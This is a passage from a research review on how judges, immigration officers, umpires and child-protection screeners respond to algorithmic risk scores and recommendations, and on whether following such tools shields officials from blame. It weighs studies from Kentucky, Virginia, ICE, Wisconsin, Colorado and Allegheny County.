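Albright uses the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges were already using the risk category when it was optional. Defendants on both sides of that line got the same recommendation, so the gap there reflects only the label. The gap was 7.9 percentage points when the label was optional and 9.9 when it was compulsory. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that judges were already using the category in about 80 per cent of cases. If so, the label was new in only a fifth of cases, and Albright calculates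 that it could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points at the higher line, leaving between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself.

This is the source of the 30 to 40 per cent rise, which applies to borderline defendants. The rise is modest in absolute terms. Out of every 100 of these defendants, 21 or 22 would get no money bail instead of 16.

The 80 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation. It relies on less than three months of data from before the law, and on the assumption that judges used the category equally often at both lines. If they had used it in only half of cases, the label could account for all 6.2 points by the same arithmetic. Albright's range of 30 to 40 per cent also treats each estimate as exact, so it understates the uncertainty.

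To avoid this problem, Albright separately examined people facing only misdemeanour charges who scored 0 points, meaning they had no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors on the form. They made up 7 per cent of cases. A judge can easily see that such a person is low-risk without a label, so making the label compulsory should have given judges almost no new information. Yet the share with no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

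Better information does not easily explain that rise. But the check cannot fully separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the compulsory label, because a judge who already knew that a defendant was low-risk may still have felt safer once a pretrial officer had to say so. Both gave the judge something to cite if the release went wrong.

### Virginia's two sentencing tools

Most Kentucky judges had the scores before the recommendation. Virginia introduced both together, in two tools for sentencing people convicted of felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences before and after Virginia adopted the tools, using offenders the tools did not cover as the comparison group.

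Virginia's sentencing guidelines already recommended a range for each case, and a judge who went outside it had to explain why in writing. Each tool widened the range for some offenders, so judges could give them sentences that would previously have needed an explanation.

From July 2002, courts scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if they had no violent convictions and the guidelines recommended jail or prison. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. If someone scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended diversion. Diversion meant probation or a similar penalty instead of jail, and probation or a shorter jail term instead of prison.

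The tool for sex offenders, in use since July 2001, could make recommendations harsher instead of more lenient. *Sentencing Guidelines Data*, from the state's sentencing commission (VCSC), describes it as extending the high end of the recommended range. Depending on which of three cut-offs an offender's score reached, the maximum rose by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. If the guidelines gave a maximum of ten years, a high scorer's maximum could become 15, 20 or 40. A low score did not change the recommendation for someone convicted of rape.

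In both cases the scores only ranked offenders, without giving the judge anyone's chance of committing another crime. Estimates in the 2019 working paper show that judges still responded to the cut-offs.

| | Nonviolent tool | Sex-offender tool |
|---|---|---|
| What changed at the cut-off | Low scorers got a recommendation of diversion | High scorers got a higher maximum |
| Chance of jail or prison just above the cut-off, compared with just below | 6 points higher | 6 points higher |
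| Sentence length just above the cut-off, compared with just below | About 23% longer | About 34% longer |
| Average effect on the chance of jail or prison | No clear change | Down 5 points (rape only) |
| Average effect on sentence length | No clear change | Down about 24% (rape only) |

The sex-offender tool's jumps of 6 points and 34 per cent were measured at its lowest cut-off, because too few cases fell near the two higher ones.

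The journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Its *Online Appendix* (2023) covers the nonviolent tool and broadly confirms the earlier figures. People just above the cut-off got sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, compared with an average sentence of about 10.7 months. On average, the likelihood of jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point and sentences were about 4 per cent longer, but both effects could be due to chance. The working paper also reported a small rise in reoffending, which the appendix puts at 0.8 of a percentage point within three years of sentencing. That rise could also be due to chance.

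A tool whose only advice was to be lenient did not make judges more lenient overall. Judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44 per cent of cases. The recommendations would have made a large difference if judges had always followed them. In one of Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, keeping every low-risk offender out of jail and prison cuts the share locked up by 19 percentage points. In another, which gives low-risk offenders bound for prison a year in jail instead, the cut is 7 points.

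The other part of the explanation is that the tool also affected people who got no recommendation. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest, although nothing on the cover sheet advised judges to be harsher with high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded as much to the absence of a recommendation as to its presence.

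### Why did sentences for rape fall?

The sex-offender tool could only justify longer sentences, yet people convicted of rape became less likely to go to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, found that sentences for sexual assault did rise, as intended. The state had raised only the top of the recommended range for rape, but for sexual assault it had also raised the bottom, so a lenient sentence was more likely to need a written explanation.

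The two falls for rape in the table probably overlap. Stevenson and Doleac measured sentence length on a nearly logarithmic scale, on which replacing a short sentence with none counts as a very large drop. If five people in a hundred avoided a 12-month sentence and nobody else's sentence changed, the average on that scale would fall by about 16 per cent. The total time people served for rape may therefore have fallen by much less than 24 per cent.

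Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool protected judges politically. Several judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. If a person given a lenient sentence reoffends, the judge can cite a low score as a second opinion. They mention Aaron Persky, a California judge who in 2016 sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault and lost his job after a public campaign. A low risk score might not have saved his job, but his defenders could have cited it.

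This would also explain why the nonviolent tool had no such effect. A judge who is lenient with a shoplifter is unlikely to end up on the news if the shoplifter steals again, so the judge has less need for protection from blame.

A rival explanation is that the tool simply gave judges information about risk. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this, because judges could not have learned from a ranking that sex offenders were less dangerous on average than they had thought. But a ranking can reduce the average sentence without changing judges' view of the average risk. Almost everyone convicted of a sex offence was already going to jail or prison, so low scores could lower the incarceration rate but high scores could do little to raise it. If sentence length fell mostly because of the few people who avoided incarceration, information could explain much of that fall too.

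The contrast between rape and sexual assault suggests that judges care whether they have to explain a lenient sentence, which fits the idea that they want protection from criticism. But the higher minimum for sexual assault could also explain the contrast, because it may have prevented any leniency that the scores would otherwise have produced, whether by informing judges or by protecting them from criticism.

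A low score may also have protected prosecutors from blame. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated. They face election every four years, while the legislature appoints judges to eight-year terms. A prosecutor who agreed to a light sentence for rape would have had at least as much use for a low score as the judge.

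Stevenson and Doleac had no scores for people sentenced before the tool existed, so they could not check directly whether sentences fell for low-scoring offenders. They inferred it from the lower average sentence and the jump at the cut-off. It is plausible that the scores shielded judges from political blame for leniency, as judges themselves suggested, but the data do not rule out the simpler explanation that low scores changed some judges' minds about individual offenders.

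### The immigration tool stops recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether many of the people it is trying to deport will be detained while their cases continue. Its officers use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. In 2015 the agency removed the tool's option to recommend bond, which lets someone go free after paying a deposit. The tool could still recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. In 2017 the agency removed release as well.

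*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the 2017 revision. Releases fell from around 10 to around 5 per cent of all decisions. Officers could still release someone against the tool's recommendation, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

Because the change was sudden, the tool is a more likely cause than a gradual shift in officers' attitudes or in the people they arrested. But the timing doesn't show how the tool changed their decisions because, as Albright points out, its predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations. An officer who would have released someone under the old system might have detained a similar person under the new one because the tool now rated that person as more dangerous.

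The effect of the agency's policy is just as hard to separate from the effect of the tool. Officers can infer something about what their managers want from a tool that can never recommend release, regardless of what they learn from it about the person in front of them. If an officer then detains more people, it could be because the officer believes they are dangerous, wants to please the managers, or is afraid of standing out.

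Supervisors' behaviour suggests that policy played a part. After the revision, the people whom officers chose to release against the tool's advice probably included some whom the old version would have recommended for release. These decisions should have been easier to defend, but supervisors overruled officers more often than before, so they seem to have become less tolerant of release itself.

Officers also followed recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before. If the new tool recommended detaining some people whom the old one would have recommended releasing, its advice had become a weaker sign of danger, and an officer who used it only as information should have overridden it much more often. This assumes officers knew how the tool had changed. In *Risk Assessment as Policy*, Hausman notes that officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and knows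 of no setting where judges are so compliant. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may lack the independence to disagree. If so, managers can change policy by revising the software, without announcing the change.

Both changes were large, but Kentucky's judges were freer to ignore the tool than ICE officers were. The judges could set bail as they liked if they gave a brief reason, and no supervisor checked each decision. ICE officers worked for the agency that had rewritten the tool, and a supervisor could reverse them within the same case. The 50% drop in ICE releases reflects both the officers' own response and their supervisors' power to overrule them, so it doesn't cleanly measure how far a recommendation can move someone who is free to ignore it.

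### A randomised trial finds little effect

More than 40 US counties use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool. According to Albright, it adds up points for nine risk factors, and its developers derived the weights from about 750,000 past cases. Kentucky adopted it in July 2013, after the period that Albright studied.

Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from a trial of the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated the assessment in every case, but the judge saw it only if the case number was even. The assessment included scores for the defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, a warning about violent crime, and a recommendation on bail. On average, showing the judge the assessment had little effect on the bail decision or on how defendants behaved afterwards.

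A trial rules out other causes better than a before-and-after comparison does, so this one deserves more weight on whether a judge decides differently in cases where the assessment is provided. But it did not test whether judges decide differently after a legislature tells them all to release more people.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With 1,891 cases split about evenly between two groups, the difference between the groups' percentages has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 percentage points. The trial would very probably have detected a change as large as the 15 points in Kentucky's broader comparison. But it could easily have missed the 4.6 to 6.2 points that Albright estimates for borderline cases, especially since only some of the trial's cases would have been borderline.

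### How the results can fit together

These places differ in many ways besides their tools, so any explanation of the different effects is tentative. The effects may differ partly because averages hide opposite changes. A new score gives judges reasons to be stricter with some people and more lenient with others. In Virginia, those changes roughly cancelled out among nonviolent offenders. Imai and colleagues found weak signs of something similar in Wisconsin, where the assessment seemed to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

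Most Kentucky judges were already using the risk categories before the law took effect, so any extra strictness towards high-risk defendants was already part of their decisions. The law added only recommendations for leniency, and judges became more lenient without becoming harsher towards anyone else. An agency that introduces scores and lenient recommendations together should therefore expect a smaller average effect than Kentucky's, even if its officials respond to the recommendations just as strongly, because any strictness prompted by the scores would offset some of the leniency.

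The effort and risk of ignoring the advice also differed. A Kentucky judge who set bail against the recommendation had to give a reason, however brief. An ICE officer who released someone against the recommendation risked being overruled. A Virginia judge who ignored a ticked box recommending diversion and imposed the ordinary prison term was still within the guidelines and did not have to explain the sentence. The box therefore protected judges who chose diversion without pressuring others to do the same.

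The source of the advice may also matter. If a release goes wrong, a judge can defend it better by citing the legislature's recommendation than by citing a form, because the legislature has the authority to decide how many people the state should jail. In the trial, the judge had only the form, and had it in half the cases. If using the assessment in even-numbered cases taught a judge to look for the same warning signs in the odd-numbered cases, which the same court handled without it, the two groups would have ended up more alike, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect on the court as a whole.

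Timing could explain some of the rest. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied a large Texas county that abruptly introduced risk assessment for bail. Judges set bonds that required no money 6.5 per cent more often, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither change lasted more than two months. Researchers who looked only at the first few weeks would have judged the policy a success, even though its average effect over two years was close to zero.

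## Does public scrutiny push officials towards the score, and does following it spare them blame?

Elected judges have more to lose from a bad release just before an election than a year later, though the defendants and their scores are much the same. Elections therefore let researchers study how judges respond to the threat of blame when the information they have does not change. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges during competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges who were running became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Shortly after the vote, they returned to their usual decisions.

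### Bail judges before an election

The online appendix to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes are High* covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the 55 judges were up for re-election in 2017, and they heard about a quarter of the cases. Their defendants closely resembled those of the other judges. In both groups, 43 per cent faced a felony charge and the tool recommended detaining 20 per cent.

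Angelova and colleagues tracked the gap between the two groups' decisions each quarter. A change that affected every judge, such as a rise in local crime, should leave the gap roughly the same. So if the gap opens before the election and closes after it, the election is the most likely reason.

The judges could have followed the tool much more closely. Over the whole period, they released 67 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining and 88 per cent of those it recommended releasing. The study's abstract doesn't give the size of the pre-election rise in detention, but even a large rise would affect a small share of defendants, because the tool recommended detaining only a fifth of them. If judges detained an extra 10 out of every 100 people in that group, 2 more out of every 100 defendants overall would go to jail.

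Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively. But an improvement would be hard to detect. If a quarter of the 2 extra people detained per 100 defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, detaining them would prevent only half a case of misconduct per 100 defendants. The judges up for re-election together heard fewer than 900 cases every three months, so their misconduct rate could easily move by 2 percentage points by chance. The result rules out a large gain in safety, but it doesn't show whether the extra detentions were pointless.

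The study also cannot show that the tool caused the extra strictness, because every judge had the tool. A judge who became less willing to take risks before an election would also detain more high-risk defendants, since many of the borderline cases are in that group. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts the same increase, but because an election makes it riskier for judges to defy advice to detain. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing defendants just above and just below the score at which the advice changes. A general reluctance to take risks should raise detention by similar amounts on both sides of that line, while fear of defying the tool should raise it mainly on the side where the tool recommends detention.

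### After another defendant's violent arrest

Pressure can also move judges away from a tool's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They looked at hearings held just after police had arrested a different defendant, who was free awaiting trial, for homicide or another very serious violent crime. That arrest revealed almost nothing about the next person in court. Yet many judges became much more likely to detain defendants whom the tool rated as low-risk, and the misconduct rate among the people they released did not detectably change.

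This reaction came mostly from judges whose overrides were probably less accurate than the tool, a group that included most of the city's judges. It was strongest towards defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for serious violence.

Angelova and colleagues attribute this reaction to judges misjudging risk. A vivid case makes a rare event seem more likely, especially when the next defendant resembles the last one. Fear of blame could also explain it, because a second violent arrest so soon after the first would look terrible. But judges who were better at predicting reacted less, even though they worked in the same city with the same newspapers, which slightly favours the first explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because judges who are worse at predicting may also have more reason to worry about blame.

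Judges became stricter both before elections and after violent arrests. This moved their decisions towards the tool's recommendations before elections and away from them after violent arrests. Public scrutiny therefore makes judges more willing to accept a recommendation to detain, and perhaps less willing to accept one to release, but it doesn't seem to make them trust scores more.

techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) describes interviews with judges by a researcher named Esthappan. When the judges thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, they often deferred to the score, because a mistake would do little harm to their reputations. They were more sceptical of scores in cases of rape or domestic violence, partly because they believed that a man who beats his partner can be dangerous even without a long criminal record, and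 that the tool gave too little weight to this. A judge who overrides a low score in such a case may be avoiding blame, correcting the tool, or both.

A child's death that makes the news could affect hotline screeners in the same way, but a rise in removals after such a death would be hard to interpret. Removals could rise even if screeners treated each score as they had before, because teachers and doctors might report more families, managers might lower the score at which staff must investigate, and family courts might approve more removals. In a county like Allegheny, researchers could test for a change in screeners' decisions directly by comparing how they handled calls with the same score, such as 12 out of 20, in the months before and after the death. They would also have to check that the families with that score were similar in both periods.

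### When a machine can overrule the official in public

Researchers rarely know for certain which bail or child protection decisions were mistakes, but they do know which line calls in professional tennis were. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, then shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed. If Hawk-Eye contradicts the call, the officials have to reverse it in front of the crowd.

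Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could count the officials' mistakes by the same standard, including those nobody challenged. The table shows mistakes per 100 calls for balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line.

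| | Out ball called "in" | In ball called "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before players could challenge | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Afterwards, first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Afterwards, once challenges had corrected some | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Officials became more likely to call close balls in. The shift was largest within 20 millimetres of the line, less than a third of the width of a ball. In that range, the share of out balls that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent, and the share of in balls wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

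A wrong "out" call is more awkward to reverse than a wrong "in" call. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the reversal usually settles the point. But a wrong "out" call stops play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were trying to avoid having "out" calls reversed.

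Challenges corrected 34 per cent of the wrong "in" calls but only 22 per cent of the wrong "out" calls, so officials who just wanted fewer reversals would have called more balls out. The officials instead called more balls in, which suggests that they cared more about how unpleasant a reversal would be than about how likely it was.

The estimates are rough, however. For balls just outside the line, the rise could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 16 percentage points. The 4.1-point fall just inside the line could be due to chance, though the 7.7-point fall between 20 and 40 millimetres inside was clearer. Most matches without challenges also came from earlier tournaments, so something else may have changed in the meantime. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance.

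Changes within matches provide better support. Officials became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye had reversed an "out" call, and less likely to after it had reversed an "in" call. The response was stronger after a wrong "out" call, as expected if that is the reversal officials dread. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this isn't a clean experiment either, but it doesn't rely on comparing tournaments from different years.

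Baseball umpires' calls also moved closer to the strike zone that the machine enforces after Major League Baseball began to let players challenge ball and strike calls in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4 million pitches from that season and earlier ones, and found a larger shift than earlier trends would suggest. After a call was reversed, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the zone they had got wrong, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. The league also redefined the strike zone that season, so some of the overall change may be umpires learning the new rule.

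These results may not apply directly to casework. Umpires make a call before Hawk-Eye reviews it, whereas parole officers and screeners usually see the score before deciding. Hawk-Eye's role is closer to that of supervisors who check finished decisions, like those who overruled immigration officers' decisions to release people. Hawk-Eye is also nearly always right, while every risk score is far less accurate. Almog and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a less reliable system whose output they can reasonably dispute.

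The biggest difference between tennis and bail is that a replay can expose either kind of mistake, while nothing can show a judge that a jailed defendant would have come to court. If officials respond to review as the tennis umpires did, by moving towards whichever mistake causes them less trouble, then reviewing bail decisions will tend to make judges stricter. The tennis evidence supports the direction of that prediction but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

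It also shows how an agency could overestimate the value of checking its staff's decisions. Almog and colleagues compared Hawk-Eye's value given the calls officials actually made with its value if they had kept making the same first calls as before. When both kinds of mistake did equal harm, the change in behaviour made the system more valuable, because officials made fewer mistakes in total. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the change made the system less valuable, because officials had moved towards the worse mistake. A child-protection agency could overestimate the value of checking in the same way if it assumed its screeners would carry on as before.

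### Does the public go easier on a judge who followed the tool?

The evidence so far concerns what officials do when they fear blame. Whether following a tool reduces that blame is a separate question. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, examines the idea that officials are blamed less for following a tool and more for defying it. The paper traces this idea through work by legal scholars and ethicists, then tests it on the American public.

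Their first experiment had 2,765 participants across two samples. Everyone read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another crash and killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and had either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison. All participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, on a scale from 1 to 10.

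The judge who followed the algorithm received slightly more blame than the judge who decided alone, by about 0.8 of a point, so following it did not give cover. The judge who rejected the algorithm's warning also received more blame than the judge who decided alone, by about half a point. The difference between the judge who followed the algorithm and the one who rejected its warning could have been due to chance. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer made no clear difference. None of this affected people's willingness to vote for the judge.

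Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Many arguments that a tool gives officials cover assume a fixed amount of blame, so that any blame placed on the tool is taken off the official. That assumption did not hold for these respondents.

In the second experiment, with 1,423 new participants, the same two increases appeared but were smaller and could have been due to chance. The two experiments show that following an algorithm gave judges no noticeable protection and that defying it brought no special penalty. They do not establish that following it gets judges into extra trouble.

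The second experiment also looked at why respondents blamed the judge. Those who trusted experts most put about 33 per cent more blame on a judge who defied the algorithm than those who trusted experts least. Most respondents trusted experts too little for defiance to increase the blame they put on the judge. Other respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to do the job, and one explained that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm. The estimate deserves little weight because the extra blame was too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment, and Ozer and colleagues note that the result is fragile.

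The experiments tested only one kind of mistake, a lenient decision that ended in a death, so they don't show how people would judge an official who followed a tool's advice and jailed a harmless person. The respondents were also unusually careful readers. The second experiment excluded 60 per cent of those who started, mostly for failing an attention check. A voter who half-hears an advertisement saying that the judge "ignored a warning" may react differently from someone who has read a balanced paragraph about the case.

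### The blame officials expect

These findings seem to conflict with Albright's explanation that judges in Kentucky expected the recommendation to protect them from blame, because Ozer and colleagues' respondents did not blame decision-makers any less for following one.

Both can be right, because judges act on the blame they expect, which may differ from how the public would react. A judge could wrongly believe for years that following a recommendation protects them from blame. The judges in the election study heard about 700 cases each in under three years, and very few releases end in a crime that makes the news, so a judge may retire without finding out how much a recommendation would have helped.

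Judges may also care more about the opinion of a newspaper editor, a local party chairman or the district attorney than that of the ordinary members of the public whom Ozer and colleagues asked. Some of these observers may know how the system works, as did the critics of Milwaukee's district attorney who cited the risk assessment, and they might accept a defence that doesn't persuade voters.

Another difference is that the survey's advice came from an algorithm "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", while Kentucky's came from the legislature, which gives a judge a stronger defence. Ozer and colleagues' results therefore count against the idea that a score protects officials just because it is a score, but less against Albright's reading of the Kentucky law.

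Lawsuits might also assign blame differently from surveys, because a jury hearing a negligence claim against a doctor must decide whether the doctor departed from accepted practice, and an ordinary survey question about blame has no such standard. This matters more for caseworkers and parole officers, who may have to justify a decision to a disciplinary panel, than for judges, who answer mainly to voters or to whoever appoints them.

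### Do agencies adopt tools to deflect blame?

The agency usually decides whether to have a tool, rather than the individual official, and it may have its own reasons. The political scientist Christopher Hood lists formulas, algorithms and computer programs among the ways public bodies avoid blame. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, argue that organisations have always protected themselves by following rules, because a rule that limits an official's discretion also limits the official's responsibility. In their account, an algorithm goes further than a rule because it produces an answer for the particular case.

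Hartmann and Wenzelburger expected the desire to avoid blame to be especially strong in criminal justice, where mistakes are serious and the press reports them eagerly. They interviewed officials in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, which used a risk tool called COMPAS both before and after trial. The officials did not directly mention avoiding blame. They valued the score because it gave them a probability that a prisoner would reoffend after early release, which they previously had to guess. They relied on it heavily even when they only partly understood how the tool worked.

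Few people would tell an interviewer that they bought software to protect themselves, so the officials' silence is weak evidence against the theory. Hartmann and Wenzelburger instead look at behaviour, and report that officials who used to play safe, for example by locking people up when in doubt, now rely on the score. They think the chance to deflect blame contributed to this change. It may have, but an official who jailed people out of uncertainty would also jail fewer of them after learning that many were low-risk. The case study can't separate the effect of being able to shift blame from the effect of having more information.

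Some critics have the opposite worry, that the person who formally makes the decision will take the blame for the machine's mistakes. They think keeping a "human in the loop" mainly gives the public someone to be angry with. Experiments by Ozer and colleagues partly support this worry. Respondents blamed the judge at least as much when the algorithm had given bad advice as when the judge had decided alone, but they also blamed the algorithm.

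Both worries can be true, because a tool can protect the agency from blame without protecting the official. Managers choose the tool and the score at which it recommends detention or an investigation. After a disaster, they can say that they gave their staff a modern tool and that a trained professional made the final decision. The official can't use this defence if the public expects professionals to think for themselves. Immigration officers were in roughly this position when they still released people after their managers had removed release as an option in the tool.

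## What do child-protection staff and their supervisors do with risk scores?

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) found that child-protection teams in a Colorado trial who could see a risk score investigated about as many families as teams who could not, but chose different ones, and that the children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The score could easily have led staff to investigate more families, because a worker who wrongly closes a call risks far more criticism than one who orders a needless visit. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a stricter response in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where more of the highest-risk children went into foster care when supervisors could see a score.

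### How Allegheny County's tool works

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline, the screener checks the caller's details against official records and adds any relevant household members. The screener then looks up the names in the county's data warehouse and generates a score, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department.

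The warehouse holds hundreds of facts about these children and adults, including criminal records and earlier dealings with child protection. A screener can't weigh all of them during one call. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool reduces them to the score from 1 to 20. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the county wanted the score to help when a call leaves the danger unclear. A neighbour who reports shouting, for example, may know nothing about the family's past.

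Screeners must send an investigator when the allegation is abuse, but they may close a call about neglect (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*). For most neglect calls, the screener sees a score, such as 12, with no instruction about what to do. The highest scores, such as 20, also carry a recommendation to investigate. The county's protocol makes an investigation the default for these calls, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close one. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

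Screeners who depart from the default must justify the decision to a supervisor, but the public is unlikely to hear about it. When the Associated Press investigated the tool in 2022, it could not identify any family the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed. Any blame for ignoring a high score will therefore come mostly from inside the agency, unless a child dies and an inquiry examines the file.

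The county's evaluations would not easily detect over-caution by screeners. The 2019 evaluation counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, but the agency itself decides whether to take further action. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, set out to test whether the tool increased the share of "higher risk" children whom screeners sent for investigation. A screener who investigated every high-scoring family out of fear would do well on that measure. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also looked for fewer repeat reports and removals, which fear alone would be less likely to produce.

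### Racial disparities in Allegheny

Whether the tool made decisions in Allegheny fairer depends on the comparison. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and found that the gaps between black and white children narrowed in investigations, case openings and removals from home. Rhema Vaithianathan helped develop the tool and co-wrote the Rittenhouse study, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

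Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with the decisions the scores alone would have produced, and concluded that the screeners reduced racial disparities. Screeners can do this because they hear about the present incident, while the score mostly reflects a family's past contact with government. If the county used to investigate black families more readily, those families will have longer records and higher scores for that reason alone. A screener who knows this can discount the score when the new allegation is minor.

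These two findings are compatible. Suppose that screeners investigated 50 per cent of black children and 40 per cent of white children before they had the tool, and that following the score alone would mean investigating 55 and 40 per cent. If screeners who see the score investigate 45 and 40 per cent, the gap is 5 percentage points, compared with 10 before the tool and 15 under the score alone.

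*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that black and white children with the same score were investigated at different rates at most score levels. It attributed the gap to other features of the cases, including a software fault that affected black and white families unequally. This is some evidence that screeners were not responding to race itself, but adjusting for other features can hide unfairness if unfair treatment shaped those features.

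### Two randomised trials

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five staff, led by a supervisor, met there each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They had a few minutes for each family, and all had to agree. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports.

The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. It randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden, and a household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. After hearing the allegation, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. Staff did not have to consult it and faced no penalty for ignoring it. Their notes show they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

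Like Allegheny's tool, this one predicted whether a child would be removed to foster care within two years. In a randomly chosen pair of children, one whom the county later removed and one whom it did not, the removed child would have the higher score about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in Allegheny. The score summarised records that staff could already look up and did not use the new allegation.

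Baron and colleagues studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. They randomised whether the supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records.

| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed scrutiny |
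| Highest-risk children | Investigated no more often | More foster placements and services |
| Lower-risk children | No clear change overall, but fewer investigations of low-scoring black children | Little change |
| Later harm | 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury | Fewer new maltreatment reports |
| Racial gaps | Smaller, but perhaps by chance | No evidence that they widened |

#### How firm is the fall in injuries?

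In the Colorado trial, injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent.

Grimon and Mills put more weight on an index that combines injury admissions with five other measures: emergency and other urgent admissions, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries and diagnosed maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a change that chance alone would produce about 5 times in 100. The result is more convincing than a fall in injuries alone because all six measures fell, by between 12 and 44 per cent.

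The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, lists many outcomes, including the length of team notes and the rate of investigation. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six hospital measures beforehand but had not decided how to combine them. Several other ways of combining them gave similar results, though a simple count of hospital visits gave a weaker result.

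The largest difference was among the most seriously affected children. About 1.5 per cent of children in the group without scores were in the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample on the index, compared with about 0.6 per cent in the group with scores, or roughly 35 children against 14 if the groups were of equal size. Better decisions could explain the whole difference only if the teams helped a large share of a few dozen children and the help worked. This is possible, partly because many families came up more than once, but the result rests on so few children that it needs repeating.

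One check supports the conclusion that showing staff the scores improved children's outcomes. For 11 per cent of the children in the group with scores, staff tried to see the score but couldn't because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as children in the group without scores. If the two groups had differed from the start, those children should have done better, like the rest of their group.

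#### How could a score help if staff didn't follow it?

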